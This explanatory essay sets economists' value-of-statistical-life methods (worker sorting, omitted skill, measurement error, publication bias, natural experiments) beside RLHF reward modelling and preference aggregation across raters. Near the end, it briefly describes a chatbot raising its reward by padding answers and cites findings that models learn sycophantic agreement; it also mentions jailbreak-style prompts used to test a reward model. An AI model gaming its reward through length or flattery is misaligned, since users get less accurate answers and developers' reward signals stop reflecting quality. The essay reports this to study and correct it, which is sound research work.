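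Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three models to choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. Their results also show how much comparisons between models depend on the unit. The fitted weight on access to the hotel's club was 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.94 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so relative to the noise in each model's choices, club access mattered about five times as much for Gemini. But Gemini also gave far more weight to price, so the value of club access in Hong Kong dollars was less than half as high for Gemini, at HK$849 compared with HK$1,874 for Llama. Human guests in an earlier study would pay HK$437 for club access.

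When the prompt explained that the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, the value of club access rose to HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, although the most expensive room cost only HK$3,200. This may be because the VSL formula divides by what a dollar is worth to the user, which is almost nothing when someone else is paying. The result is then huge even if the user likes the club no more than before.

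The opposite happened when the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, so Reusens and colleagues couldn't estimate how much it would pay for other features. Most real students would probably pay a few dollars more for a room they could cancel.

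## Differences between people

Two people with the same income, information and job offers may still want different amounts of extra pay for the same danger. They will tend to take different jobs, so the workers whose pay reveals a price for risk are not typical of the people for whom agencies want to value safety.

### Who takes the dangerous jobs

The workers who mind danger least tend to take the riskiest jobs, a process that Kniesner and Leeth (2010), in *Hedonic Wage Equilibrium*, call sorting. Suppose the pay that workers want for an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death is spread evenly between $500 and $2,500, and a quarter of all jobs carry that risk. Employers can fill those jobs by offering $1,000, because a quarter of workers will accept that much or less. The wage gap implies a VSL of $10 million, which is right only for the marginal worker:

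| Group | Average pay wanted | Average VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in risky jobs | $750 | $7.5 million |
| The marginal worker | $1,000 | $10 million |
| All workers | $1,500 | $15 million |
| Workers in safe jobs | $1,750 | $17.5 million |

Whether $10 million is too high or too low depends on whom a policy protects. A rule that removed the danger from the risky jobs would be worth $750 a year, on average, to the people in them, but an agency would value it at $1,000. A rule that cut everyone's risk from air pollution by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,500 per person, and the agency would also value it at $1,000.

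The VSL also depends on how many dangerous jobs there are. If machines took over most of them, so that only a tenth of jobs carried the risk, employers could fill the remaining dangerous jobs for $700 in extra pay. The measured VSL would fall to $7 million even though no one had changed their mind about danger.

Real markets offer many levels of risk, so fairly cautious workers also reveal something about their VSL when they choose among fairly safe jobs. But the most cautious workers take jobs with almost no risk, and their choices give only a lower bound. On the earlier menu of job offers, the first 1 in 10,000 of risk paid $1,300, so a worker who stayed in the safest job would have a VSL of at least $13 million, but it might be $50 million.

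Soldiers seem to be an extreme case of sorting. In a study described by Kniesner and Viscusi, Greenberg and colleagues estimated an average VSL of only $500,000 to $900,000 from how bonuses affected American soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. These soldiers had already chosen the army once, so they probably mind its dangers less than most people do. But sorting can't explain all the military results. For the Vietnam War, Rohlfs estimated a VSL of $1.6 million to $5.2 million from college enrolments to avoid the draft, and $7.4 million to $12.1 million from decisions to enlist. If sorting were the main influence, the volunteers should have had the lower values.

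### Age, sex and smoking

The VSL of American workers rises with age and then declines in their 40s, but workers in their early 60s still have a higher VSL than workers in their early 20s, who have far more years to lose. The pattern closely follows how much people spend at each age, so it seems to reflect what they can afford as well as how much life they have left.

Differences between men and women are harder to interpret. Viscusi's 2004 estimates, which used the same death rates for both sexes, were $7.0 million for men in blue-collar jobs and $8.5 million for women. When he and Hersch used separate death rates in 2008, the estimate was higher for men, at more than $8 million, than for women, at $6.4 million. Kniesner and Viscusi attribute the lower figures for women to their lower wages. The VSL formula multiplies the percentage premium for risk by the wage, so a premium that gives people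 on $25 an hour a VSL of $10 million gives people on $20 an hour only $8 million. The gap in this example comes from wages and isn't evidence that the two groups differ in how much they mind danger.

In the 2008 study, smokers and non-smokers had similar VSLs, although we might expect people who already accept a large risk to their health to accept other risks for less pay. The VSL was $8.1 million for male smokers and $8.5 million for male non-smokers, and there was no difference among women. The two groups differed more clearly on injuries, as smokers worked in jobs with more injuries and received less extra pay for them.

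Indifference to danger alone can't produce that combination. On the original menu, a worker who minds danger less takes more steps and earns a larger total premium, $3,300 for three steps compared with $1,300 for one. If smokers took three steps and earned only $1,000 extra, employers must have offered them a worse menu, because the original one paid more for the same three steps. Viscusi and Hersch reached this conclusion about smokers in 2001. Smokers have more accidents in general, so employers may expect them, rightly or wrongly, to be less productive in hazardous work.

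Mexican immigrants to the United States also face larger risks for less pay. Hersch and Viscusi found that the gap in pay for fatal risk was especially large for those who spoke little English. This suggests that the immigrants had fewer options or knew less about them, since people who speak less English have no obvious reason to care less about dying.

### Separating taste from circumstance

Economists can remove some of the differences between people by following the same workers over several years. They give each worker a separate constant in the wage equation:

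ln(wage) = aᵢ + b·risk + controls + error

The constant aᵢ absorbs everything about worker i that stays the same and affects pay equally in every job, such as ability or an employer's prejudice. The regression then estimates b from changes in each worker's own risk and pay. Kniesner and Leeth consider this the most important adjustment an economist can make, and report that it greatly narrows the range of VSL estimates. But Lavetti and Schmutte's Brazilian data showed that it can make the estimates worse when people change jobs for reasons related to pay.

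A separate constant for each worker corrects for a lower wage curve but not for a flatter one. If employers pay immigrants $2,000 less in every job, the constants account for the gap. But if they pay immigrants only $500 for a risk that earns others $1,000, a single b averages the two premiums. Economists can estimate b separately for each group, as Viscusi and Hersch did, but only for groups that the survey recorded.

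Quantile regression can show differences between workers without recorded groups. An ordinary regression estimates how risk affects average pay, whereas a quantile regression estimates how it affects pay at a chosen point in the distribution, such as the level that a tenth of similar workers fall below. This method produced the income elasticities that ranged from 2.2 among low earners to 1.2 among high earners. It shows where in the distribution the price of risk changes, but not whether the cause is taste, income or a lack of options.

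### A popular answer that does harm on average

Developers who use RLHF usually fit one reward function to all raters' pooled comparisons. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, describes the result as a fit to an average rater who matches no actual person, though it isn't a true average either.

Suppose a chatbot can either give an answer or withhold it. If it gives the answer, 70 percent of people would gain 1 unit of utility and 30 percent would lose 4. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the chatbot should withhold the answer if the aim is to make people better off on average.

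Now suppose everyone compares the two options, with a noise scale of 1. Majority members choose the answer 73.1 percent of the time and minority members 1.8 percent. Together they choose it 0.7 × 73.1 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 51.7 percent of the time, so the fitted reward is positive, at ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07.

If the penalty is weak enough, training makes the model give the favoured answer almost every time, even with a majority this narrow, as in the earlier example with two answers. More careful annotators would make the fitted reward even more misleading. If nobody made random choices, 70 percent of the labels would favour the answer and its reward would be 0.85.

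The size of the minority's loss barely affects the result. If they lost 40 instead of 4, the average effect would be −11.3, but 51.2 percent of choices would still favour the answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use a similar example to show that the harm from pooling has no upper limit.

### Why strong preferences lose influence

Aouad and colleagues also worked out how the standard method weights people. If the differences between answers' features follow a bell curve and utility is a weighted sum of those features, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's preferences. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they pick a given answer from a pair, so people who are nearly certain what they want get the least weight. For the single pair above, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a member of the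 majority and 0.018 for a member of the minority, or about an eleventh as much.

The paper overstates its result when it says that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit. In its formula, a person's influence is their weight multiplied by the strength of their preferences, and this product levels off as preferences get stronger. Someone whose preferences are 100 times as strong as the noise in their choices has about twice the influence of someone whose preferences are only as strong as the noise.

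The standard method comes close to giving each person one vote. This has merits, because a system that gave full weight to the intensity of preferences would let a few people with very strong preferences outweigh everyone else, and would reward people for exaggerating. But the standard method does not maximise average benefit, which matters to a developer who has that goal.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if annotators see every pair of answers equally often, the standard method ranks the answers by their Borda count, a score used in an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

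Suppose annotators compare a blunt answer A, a cautious answer B, and a third answer C that is a wordier copy of B. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the highest Borda count and gets the highest reward. A would have won if the developer had left out C, even though nobody prefers C to B and its presence is therefore no evidence about whether A is better than B.

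Language models often produce many versions of one answer, so this can easily happen in practice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide which answers count as close.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 percent, C's would rise to 50 percent, and A would win.

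B may still be the better choice. It is everyone's first or second preference, whereas A is the last choice of 40 percent. If each step in a person's ranking is worth 1 unit, B's average utility is 1.4 and A's is 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the steps are very unequal. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are from high-income families. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The minority who need the information lose far more than the majority gain.

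### What comparisons cannot reveal

No formula can fully solve this problem if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) proved this in *Distortion of AI Alignment* with a simple population. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the noise scale in this version of their example is 0.2. A fifth of people get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. Everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from each other answer.

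A's average utility is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08. But when people choose between A and any other answer, A's supporters choose it 99.3 percent of the time and the rest choose it 37.8 percent of the time, so about half of all choices favour A. Choices between any two of the other answers also split evenly. The data therefore look the same whichever answer has the higher average utility, and with many answers any method will almost always miss it and pick one that is 2.5 times worse.

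Gölz and colleagues call this ratio, in the worst case, a method's distortion. With one comparison per person and a large number of possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/2s) × (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s))

where s is the noise scale. The limit is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.53 when s is 0.2 and 5.0 when s is 0.1. It gets worse as people become more careful, because a careful person with a slight preference makes almost the same choices as one with a strong preference.

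Even if each person makes several comparisons, the limit still applies to any method that avoids answers that lose to every rival. Most people would want a voting rule to avoid such answers. But if A had slightly fewer supporters, it would lose narrowly to every rival and still have by far the highest average utility. A method that always found the answer with the highest average utility would therefore sometimes have to choose one that majorities reject in every comparison.

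Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other mix. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. When s is 0.2, its distortion could be as high as 6.4, and the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can make it much higher. The same concern applies to the website Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting the standard formula to users' votes. Its top model may not be the one that benefits users most on average.

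These are worst cases, and real disagreements may be less extreme. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. They didn't find the most damaging pattern, a small group with very strong preferences facing a large majority with weak ones, in any of the four. Still, a developer can't rule out that pattern for a new topic from pooled votes alone.

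### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy, the sign estimator, that needs no extra data. Standard fitting penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The sign estimator instead counts all wrong predictions equally and chooses the reward function that makes the fewest.

A reward function that matches the majority in every comparison ranks answers correctly if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

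In a case adapted from the paper, half of annotators like detail, so they give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of −1. The other half give accuracy a weight of 0 and brevity a weight of 1. The average weights are therefore 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity. The standard method underweights the first group, whose preferences are stronger, and gives brevity about 23 percent of the weight it gives accuracy. If we draw each pair of weights as an arrow, the fitted arrow is 13 degrees away from the true average. With enough data, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the true average.

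Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated personas, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a utility function to each persona, so they knew the true average. The sign estimator cut the angular error from 63 degrees to 41. With it, the fitted reward ranked 8 percent of pairs differently from the true average, down from 12 percent. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, that share rose to 18 percent with the standard method and 11 percent with the sign estimator.

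This is a useful improvement for a change to one line of the training objective, especially since the personas' preferences did not have to be symmetric. But one language model played all 200 people, and real annotators may disagree in ways it doesn't reproduce. The method also learns slowly. According to the theory, halving the angular error can take eight times as much data, compared with four times for most statistical estimates.

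The sign estimator also doesn't help in the 70–30 example. Those preferences are far from symmetric, and 51.7 percent of choices favour the harmful answer, so a method that follows the majority will choose it.

### Several choices from each person

Economists usually handle differences in taste with a mixed logit model. Each person follows the logit formula with their own weights, and the analyst estimates how those weights are distributed in the population:

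P(a) = Σ f(t) × P(a|t)

Here f(t) is the share of people of type t, and P(a|t) is the probability that such a person picks a. If types are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. *MixDPO* (2026) reports McFadden and Train's result that mixed logit can approximate almost any model in which people pick the option with the highest utility for them. The paper adapts direct preference optimisation by letting the strength of preferences vary between comparisons.

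Flexibility doesn't add information to the data. A 51.7 percent vote fits both the 70–30 population and one in which everyone slightly favours the answer. To tell these apart, the developer can ask each person more than once. If everyone were alike, people asked twice would contradict themselves 50 percent of the time. In the 70–30 population, they would do so only 29 percent of the time, because members of the minority almost always say no. If the developer knew that there were two types, three choices per person would be enough to work out the size of each group and what it gains or loses, and the chatbot would then withhold the answer.

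This assumes that people choose afresh each time. If they remember their first choice and repeat it, the developer learns nothing about how strong their preferences are. Using different comparisons that involve the same features would avoid this problem. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on the features, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. They add that the time someone takes to decide may indicate how strongly they feel.

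More detailed models can do worse in practice. In the simulation with 200 personas, Aouad and colleagues also tried a method that grouped annotators using the several choices each had made. With two groups, it did better than the standard method but worse than the sign estimator, and its performance fell with three or five groups.

### A reward function for each person

A chatbot that talks to one person at a time often doesn't need an average. In the 70–30 example, it could give the answer to the people who benefit and withhold it from the rest, for an average gain of 0.7. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of that person's comparisons.

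A few comparisons give a very noisy estimate, so statisticians usually blend it with the population average. This is called partial pooling, and *PEBS* applies it to reward models. The weight on the person's own estimate is

D / (D + V)

where D is the variance of preferences between people and V is the variance of the error in that person's estimate. If the two are equal, the person's own choices get half the weight. With ten times as many choices, they get 91 percent. People who use a system rarely therefore get something close to the average person's reward, which is a problem for anyone whose preferences are unusual.

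Personal rewards also don't help when one decision affects everybody. A hospital has to use one rule for allocating kidneys, even when people disagree about what it should be.

### Choosing a rule openly

When people have to share a result, some rule has to combine their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences already contains such a rule, even if nobody chose it. Rawat makes the same point about direct preference optimisation, which drops the separate reward function but still combines people's preferences.

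A developer could deliberately choose the rule for combining people's utilities. Suppose one answer gives everybody a utility of 2, and another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Halpern and colleagues point out that a rule based on the product of people's utilities would rank the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. One comparison per person isn't enough to apply that rule, since half of people would prefer each answer.

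Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximising total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. Suppose 90 percent of people gain 1 from a chatbot's answer and 10 percent lose 4, so the average gain is 0.5. With a floor of -1, nobody may lose more than 1 on average, so the chatbot can give the answer only a quarter of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.125. With a floor of zero, it can never give the answer.

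Their main result makes such problems easy to solve. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer knows which questions the system will face. One list of numbers can then summarise all of the system's effects on people's welfare, and solving a standard optimisation problem gives the best list. A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. In the example with a floor of −1, the minority's losses count 2.25 times as much as they would without it.

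In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, both standard RLHF and maximising total welfare left some people worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people were responsible for most of that reduction. A floor can therefore give a few people with unusual preferences a lot of power over everyone else, and the developer has to decide whether their objections justify that power.

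### Who sets the weights

Economists publish VSLs by age, sex, income and occupation, and agencies then choose one figure to apply to everyone. People may disagree with the choice, as they did over the higher value for children, but they can see that someone made it. Before deciding what to do in the 70–30 example, a developer who followed this practice would report that most people gain 1 and a large minority lose 4, a disagreement that the pooled reward of 0.07 hides.

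Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They trained it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which was which. The answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores for this mixed data, compared with 89 percent for the helpfulness data alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness data alone, so the model's scores revealed the conflict between the two criteria.

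They then tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model rated the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. One version of the new model, using the bottom of its estimated range as the score, did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. But the estimated range depends partly on the shape the researchers assume for it, so a developer who wants to publish a distribution should still collect several choices from each person.

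The developer also has to decide how to compare people, because the gain of 1 and the loss of 4 depend on how noisy each group's choices are, as with the careful and hurried annotators.

In ordinary RLHF, the weight each person's preferences receive depends largely on who is recruited. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that if a system faces the same mix of questions as its annotators did, and developers use the fitted preferences without exaggerating them, the system affects people's welfare as if it answered each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. Each person's weight is then their share of the labels. If the developer in the 70–30 example had recruited 60 percent of annotators from the first group and 40 percent from the second, only 45 percent of choices would have favoured the answer, and its reward would have been −0.22 instead of 0.07.

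Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should choose the weights. An agency publishes its choice of VSL in guidance that courts and later governments can challenge, whereas a developer's choice may consist only of a contract with a labelling company. If developers published who the annotators were, how many labels each group supplied and how the groups differed, other people could at least work out what weights the developers had used.

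## Confounding, measurement error and selective reporting

Even if workers know the risks and have plenty of jobs to choose from, the analyst can still get the VSL wrong. The wage equation may leave out something that affects pay, the risk figures may be poor, or researchers may publish only the results that look right.

### Skill that the data miss

Bockerman and Ilmakunnas describe how more productive workers can choose both higher pay and better conditions. Controls for schooling and experience capture only some of this productivity.

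Suppose employers pay any given worker $1,000 more to take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and some workers have a talent, missing from the data, that earns them $5,000 more in any job. If these workers hold 50 percent of the safe jobs and 30 percent of the risky ones, their talent adds $2,500 to average pay in safe jobs and $1,500 in risky jobs. The $1,000 difference cancels the risk premium, so average pay is the same in both. If they hold 70 percent of the safe jobs and still 30 percent of the risky ones, risky jobs pay $1,000 less on average, and the regression gives a VSL of minus $10 million.

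An early paper, Brown's *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, reported that previous studies gave only inconsistent support to the theory of wage premiums, with estimates that were often insignificant or had the wrong sign. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, modelled how workers with hidden differences in productivity choose jobs, and found that the resulting bias in estimated wage premiums can be "surprisingly large".

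Skill at avoiding accidents has the opposite effect. Workers differ in this skill, but the analyst gives everyone in a job the same risk. Suppose the average risk in a job is 1 in 10,000, but the last worker the employer has to attract is clumsy and faces 2 in 10,000. If that worker wants an extra $1,000 to take the job, their VSL is $5 million, but the analyst reports $10 million.

Giving each worker a separate constant controls for this kind of hidden talent, but the results still conflict. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2012), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, cite one such study with VSLs of $6.5 million to $8.2 million and another with negative VSLs. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, concludes that these methods reduced the bias from unobserved skill but drew attention to other biases.

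### Four measures of the same risk

Random error in the risk figures usually makes the VSL too low. If the errors are unrelated to everything else in the wage equation, then in a regression on risk alone

estimated slope = true slope × variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of error)

When two measures of risk have independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them equals the fraction of the true VSL that an estimate based on either measure would recover. If the correlation were 0.53, a true VSL of $10 million would be estimated as $5.3 million.

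*On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models* (Black and Kniesner, 2003) compared four measures of the risk of death at work. Two US government agencies each supplied one measure by industry and one by occupation. The lowest correlation between any two measures was 0.30. After controlling for workers' characteristics, state, industry and occupation, Black and Kniesner found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.28. Controls can worsen the bias from measurement error because they remove real differences in risk but leave the errors. If true risk and error vary equally, the estimated effect of risk on wages is half its true value. If controls then explain 80 percent of the variation in true risk and none of the error, the estimate falls to a sixth of the true value.

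Some of the error comes from sorting workers into the wrong group. In an older study that Black and Kniesner cite, employers and workers agreed on the worker's industry 84 to 92 percent of the time, but on the occupation only 58 to 81 percent of the time. Among workers whose detailed industry matched in both reports, the estimated pay for injury risk was 50 percent higher. Risk also varies within an occupation. A shop may give older men the night shifts, when robberies are more likely, so the average risk for all clerks overstates the risk to young women.

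The usual remedy for measurement error is to use a second measure of risk to correct the first. In one calculation, the corrected estimate was more than 40 times the original, but the correction works only if the errors are random. If they were, every pair of measures should have about the same covariance, because the measures would share only the true risk. With basic controls, the largest covariance was more than twice the smallest. The errors were also related to workers' characteristics, so Black and Kniesner don't trust the corrected figures. They also warn that such errors won't necessarily shrink estimates towards zero, as random errors would.

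The choice of controls mattered almost as much as the choice of risk measure. These are their estimates for white men, using the industry measure that performed best:

| Controls | VSL |
|---|---|
| Age, education, union contract and similar | $4.1 million |
| Plus state | $13.3 million |
| Plus risk of non-fatal injury | $20.1 million |
| Plus industry and occupation | $4.3 million |

Across all four measures, 7 of the 16 estimates for white men and 9 of the 16 for white women were negative.

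In a later defense of the VSL literature, Kniesner and Viscusi reply that the critique doesn't address studies using the newer death rates for each combination of industry and occupation. That is fair, but using those rates requires both the industry and the occupation to be recorded correctly, so the rates don't help when a survey lists a mining clerk as a miner.

### The spread of published estimates

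The 1,025 estimates that Viscusi collected vary widely, even among those for the United States. These figures, which Kniesner and Viscusi report, are in millions of 2015 dollars:

| Percentile | All US estimates | US estimates using the census of work deaths | Preferred estimate from each US article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 25th | 5.3 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Median | 10.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
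| 75th | 15.4 | 16.8 | 13.5 |
| 95th | 33.4 | 35.7 | 22.7 |

A rule that prevents 100 deaths for $1 billion would barely pass a cost-benefit test at the median of all US estimates. At the 25th percentile, its benefits would be about half its costs.

The right-hand column is narrower because economists tend not to select odd-looking results. Random error pushes estimates in both directions, so discarding only the low ones makes the average too high. This happens even though setting aside a negative VSL seems reasonable, since few people want to die.

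Suppose the true VSL is $10 million and each study has a standard error of $6 million. If journals publish only positive estimates that are significant at the 5 percent level, a study needs an estimate of at least $11.8 million to be published. About 38 percent of studies would be published, and their average estimate would be $16 million. If the standard error were $2 million, nearly all studies would be published and their average would be about $10 million.

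Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, used real data to show how selective reporting can inflate estimates. They estimated the dollar value of the time drivers saved per extra death in 21 states that raised a speed limit, and treated each state as a separate study. The estimates ranged from −$1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, although chance alone could explain the differences. The average was $1.14 million. Only Colorado, Iowa and South Dakota had statistically significant results, and their average was $2.31 million, so a journal that published only significant results would have about doubled the apparent value.

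Economists correct for selective reporting by checking whether less precise studies report higher values, then estimating what a perfectly precise study would find. The size of the correction varies widely. Kniesner and Viscusi describe an analysis by Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles that cut the VSL by 70 to 80 percent, to about $1.1 million. Viscusi applied similar methods to studies that used the census of work deaths, and the average fell from $14.0 million to $9.6 million. That drop of almost a third was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore.

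The result of a later analysis by Viscusi also depended on which estimates he counted. After correction, the VSL was $11.4 million using every estimate in the census-based articles, but $4.4 million using each article's preferred estimate. This difference should worry agencies, which often rely on preferred estimates. Counting every estimate avoids relying on the author's preference, but it can't recover unreported results. The correction may also be too large if the less precise studies cover people with higher VSLs.

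### Natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes people's risk or options for reasons unrelated to their other circumstances. It can let an analyst separate the effect of danger from that of skill without measuring skill.

In 1987, the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. In ordinary regressions, Ashenfelter and Greenstone found almost no relationship between speed and deaths, probably because people slow down when a road is dangerous, which confounds the comparison. When they used only the variation that came from the new limits, they found that a 10 percent rise in deaths went with a fall of about 1.1 percent in travel time, or about 133,000 hours saved per extra death. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, that time was worth $1.64 million. Adding other roads to the comparison lowered the estimate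 to $1.44 million.

The upper bound of $1.54 million in 1997 dollars lies between these two figures. It would be lower if drivers value an hour on the road at less than an hour's pay, as many travel studies find. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2002), Ashenfelter and Greenstone put the sampling error at around a third of the estimate. Rohlfs and colleagues object more fundamentally that there is no evidence that the politicians' choices reflected what typical residents wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone point out that legislators had a widely circulated report on the likely deaths, and that no state reversed its decision.

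Rohlfs and colleagues got a much higher figure from air bags, which federal rules phased in during the 1990s. Each car model had air bags as standard or not at all, and the economists compared the used prices of cars built just before and just after their model gained them. A driver's air bag prevented about 20 deaths a year per million vehicles, so at a VSL of $10 million it was worth $200 a year. When few cars had air bags, the price depended on the keenest buyers. As supply grew, it came to depend on less keen ones, which let the economists estimate how values differed between people.

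Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015) estimated a median VSL between $9 million and $11 million, compared with $6.6 million to $13.0 million in the 2012 version of the paper. At the 25th percentile, the 2012 estimates ran from −$9.6 million to $2.9 million. The negative values probably reflect distrust of air bags, since reports in 1996 and 1997 publicised their danger to young children and short drivers. Those reports also weaken the method, because prices may have fallen partly because of them.

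The lowest figure came from army re-enlistment. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) studied 430,000 American soldiers who finished their first term between 2002 and 2010. Bonuses changed abruptly and differed between occupations, while the four-year death rate for infantrymen rose from 3.5 per 1,000 to 24.6 per 1,000 between 2002 and 2007. An extra $1,000 raised the chance of re-enlisting by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra death per 1,000 soldiers lowered it by 0.26 points. A bonus of about $565 would therefore offset an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $565,000.

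This estimate is unusually stable, and it barely changed when the researchers added controls or measured expected risk in other ways. Some confounding could remain. If the wars that made service more dangerous also made soldiers feel more needed, the effect of danger would look too small, and so would the VSL. But if the Army raised bonuses when it expected people to leave, the effect of bonuses would look too small and the VSL too high.

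Greenberg and colleagues also mention a study by Lee and Taylor that used randomly assigned federal safety inspections to isolate changes in workers' risk. It comes closest to a real experiment in the ordinary labour market, and found a VSL close to the usual one:

| Source of the variation | Who chose | VSL |
|---|---|---|
| Higher speed limits | State governments | At most about $2.3 million (2015 dollars) |
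| Air bag rules | Car buyers | $10.5 million (2015 dollars) |
| Army bonuses and wartime risk | Soldiers | $0.5 million to $0.9 million (2019 dollars) |
| Random safety inspections | Workers | $8.5 million to $10.6 million (2019 dollars) |

Chance can't explain the gap between soldiers and workers. Sorting and low pay, about $30,000 a year, probably explain part of it. Even within the Army, at the same four-year risk of 8 in 1,000, the VSL was $370,000 for men in combat occupations and $2.8 million for other men. A natural experiment removes confounding for the people whose choice it affects, but their VSL may differ from other people's. The inspections study is the most relevant of the four for ordinary American workers, and it supports a VSL near $10 million.

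### Length, style and agreement

A reward model can make the same mistake as a wage regression that omits skill. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and, when just one of two answers is accurate, pick it 73 percent of the time. In 60 percent of pairs only the longer answer is accurate, in 20 percent only the shorter one is, and in the remaining 20 percent the two are equally accurate. Annotators will choose the longer answer 59 percent of the time. A reward model that can measure length but not accuracy will give the longer answer 0.37 extra points, and a chatbot trained on that reward can raise its score by padding its answers.

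In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF in their tests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues reported that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. These results show that a high reward can be poor evidence of accuracy. They don't prove that the reward models got people's preferences wrong, because people may really like long or agreeable answers.

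Developers can add controls, as economists do. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) uses a regression to adjust for answer length in a benchmark where a language model judges other models' answers. Before the adjustment, one model's win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent depending on whether it was asked to be brief or wordy. After the adjustment, the range was 41.9 to 51.6 percent. But a longer answer may be better because it covers more, and a control for length can remove that benefit too. Economists face the same problem when controlling for industry removes part of the premium for danger.

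Random errors in the labels shrink estimated rewards, much as errors in death rates shrink the estimated VSL. If a tenth of labels are reversed, a true reward difference of 1 is estimated as 0.78, and a difference of 3 as 1.83. Large differences shrink most, so the model will underrate the answers people feel most strongly about.

Selective reporting is easier to correct in AI than in economics. Suppose a developer tests 20 reward models, all truly 70 percent accurate, on 1,000 comparisons each. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 72.7 percent. Retesting the top-scoring model on new comparisons will reveal the overstatement, whereas an economist can't repeat the 1990s to check a VSL estimated from that decade's data.

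### Sensitivity to the assumed choice model

The estimate also depends on how the analyst assumes people decide. Rohlfs and colleagues describe a study of Alaskan crab captains, who choose each day whether to take their boats out. When the model assumed that captains valued each crew member's life as much as their own, the VSL was $4.2 million to $5.0 million. Estimates of what captains would accept for their own lives alone ranged from −$1.2 million to $2.2 million.

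A small error in assumptions about behaviour can greatly distort the estimated VSL. Suppose workers want $5,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the risky job pays only $1,000 extra, and the logit model's noise scale is $200. The model predicts that almost nobody will take the job. But if one worker in 1,000 takes it by ticking the wrong box, an analyst who doesn't allow for such mistakes will infer that workers want $2,381 to accept the risk, which gives a VSL of $23.8 million instead of $50 million. The estimate would be the same if the true VSL were $500 million.

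Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that small, specially chosen errors in the model of human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of people should lead to a more accurate reward.

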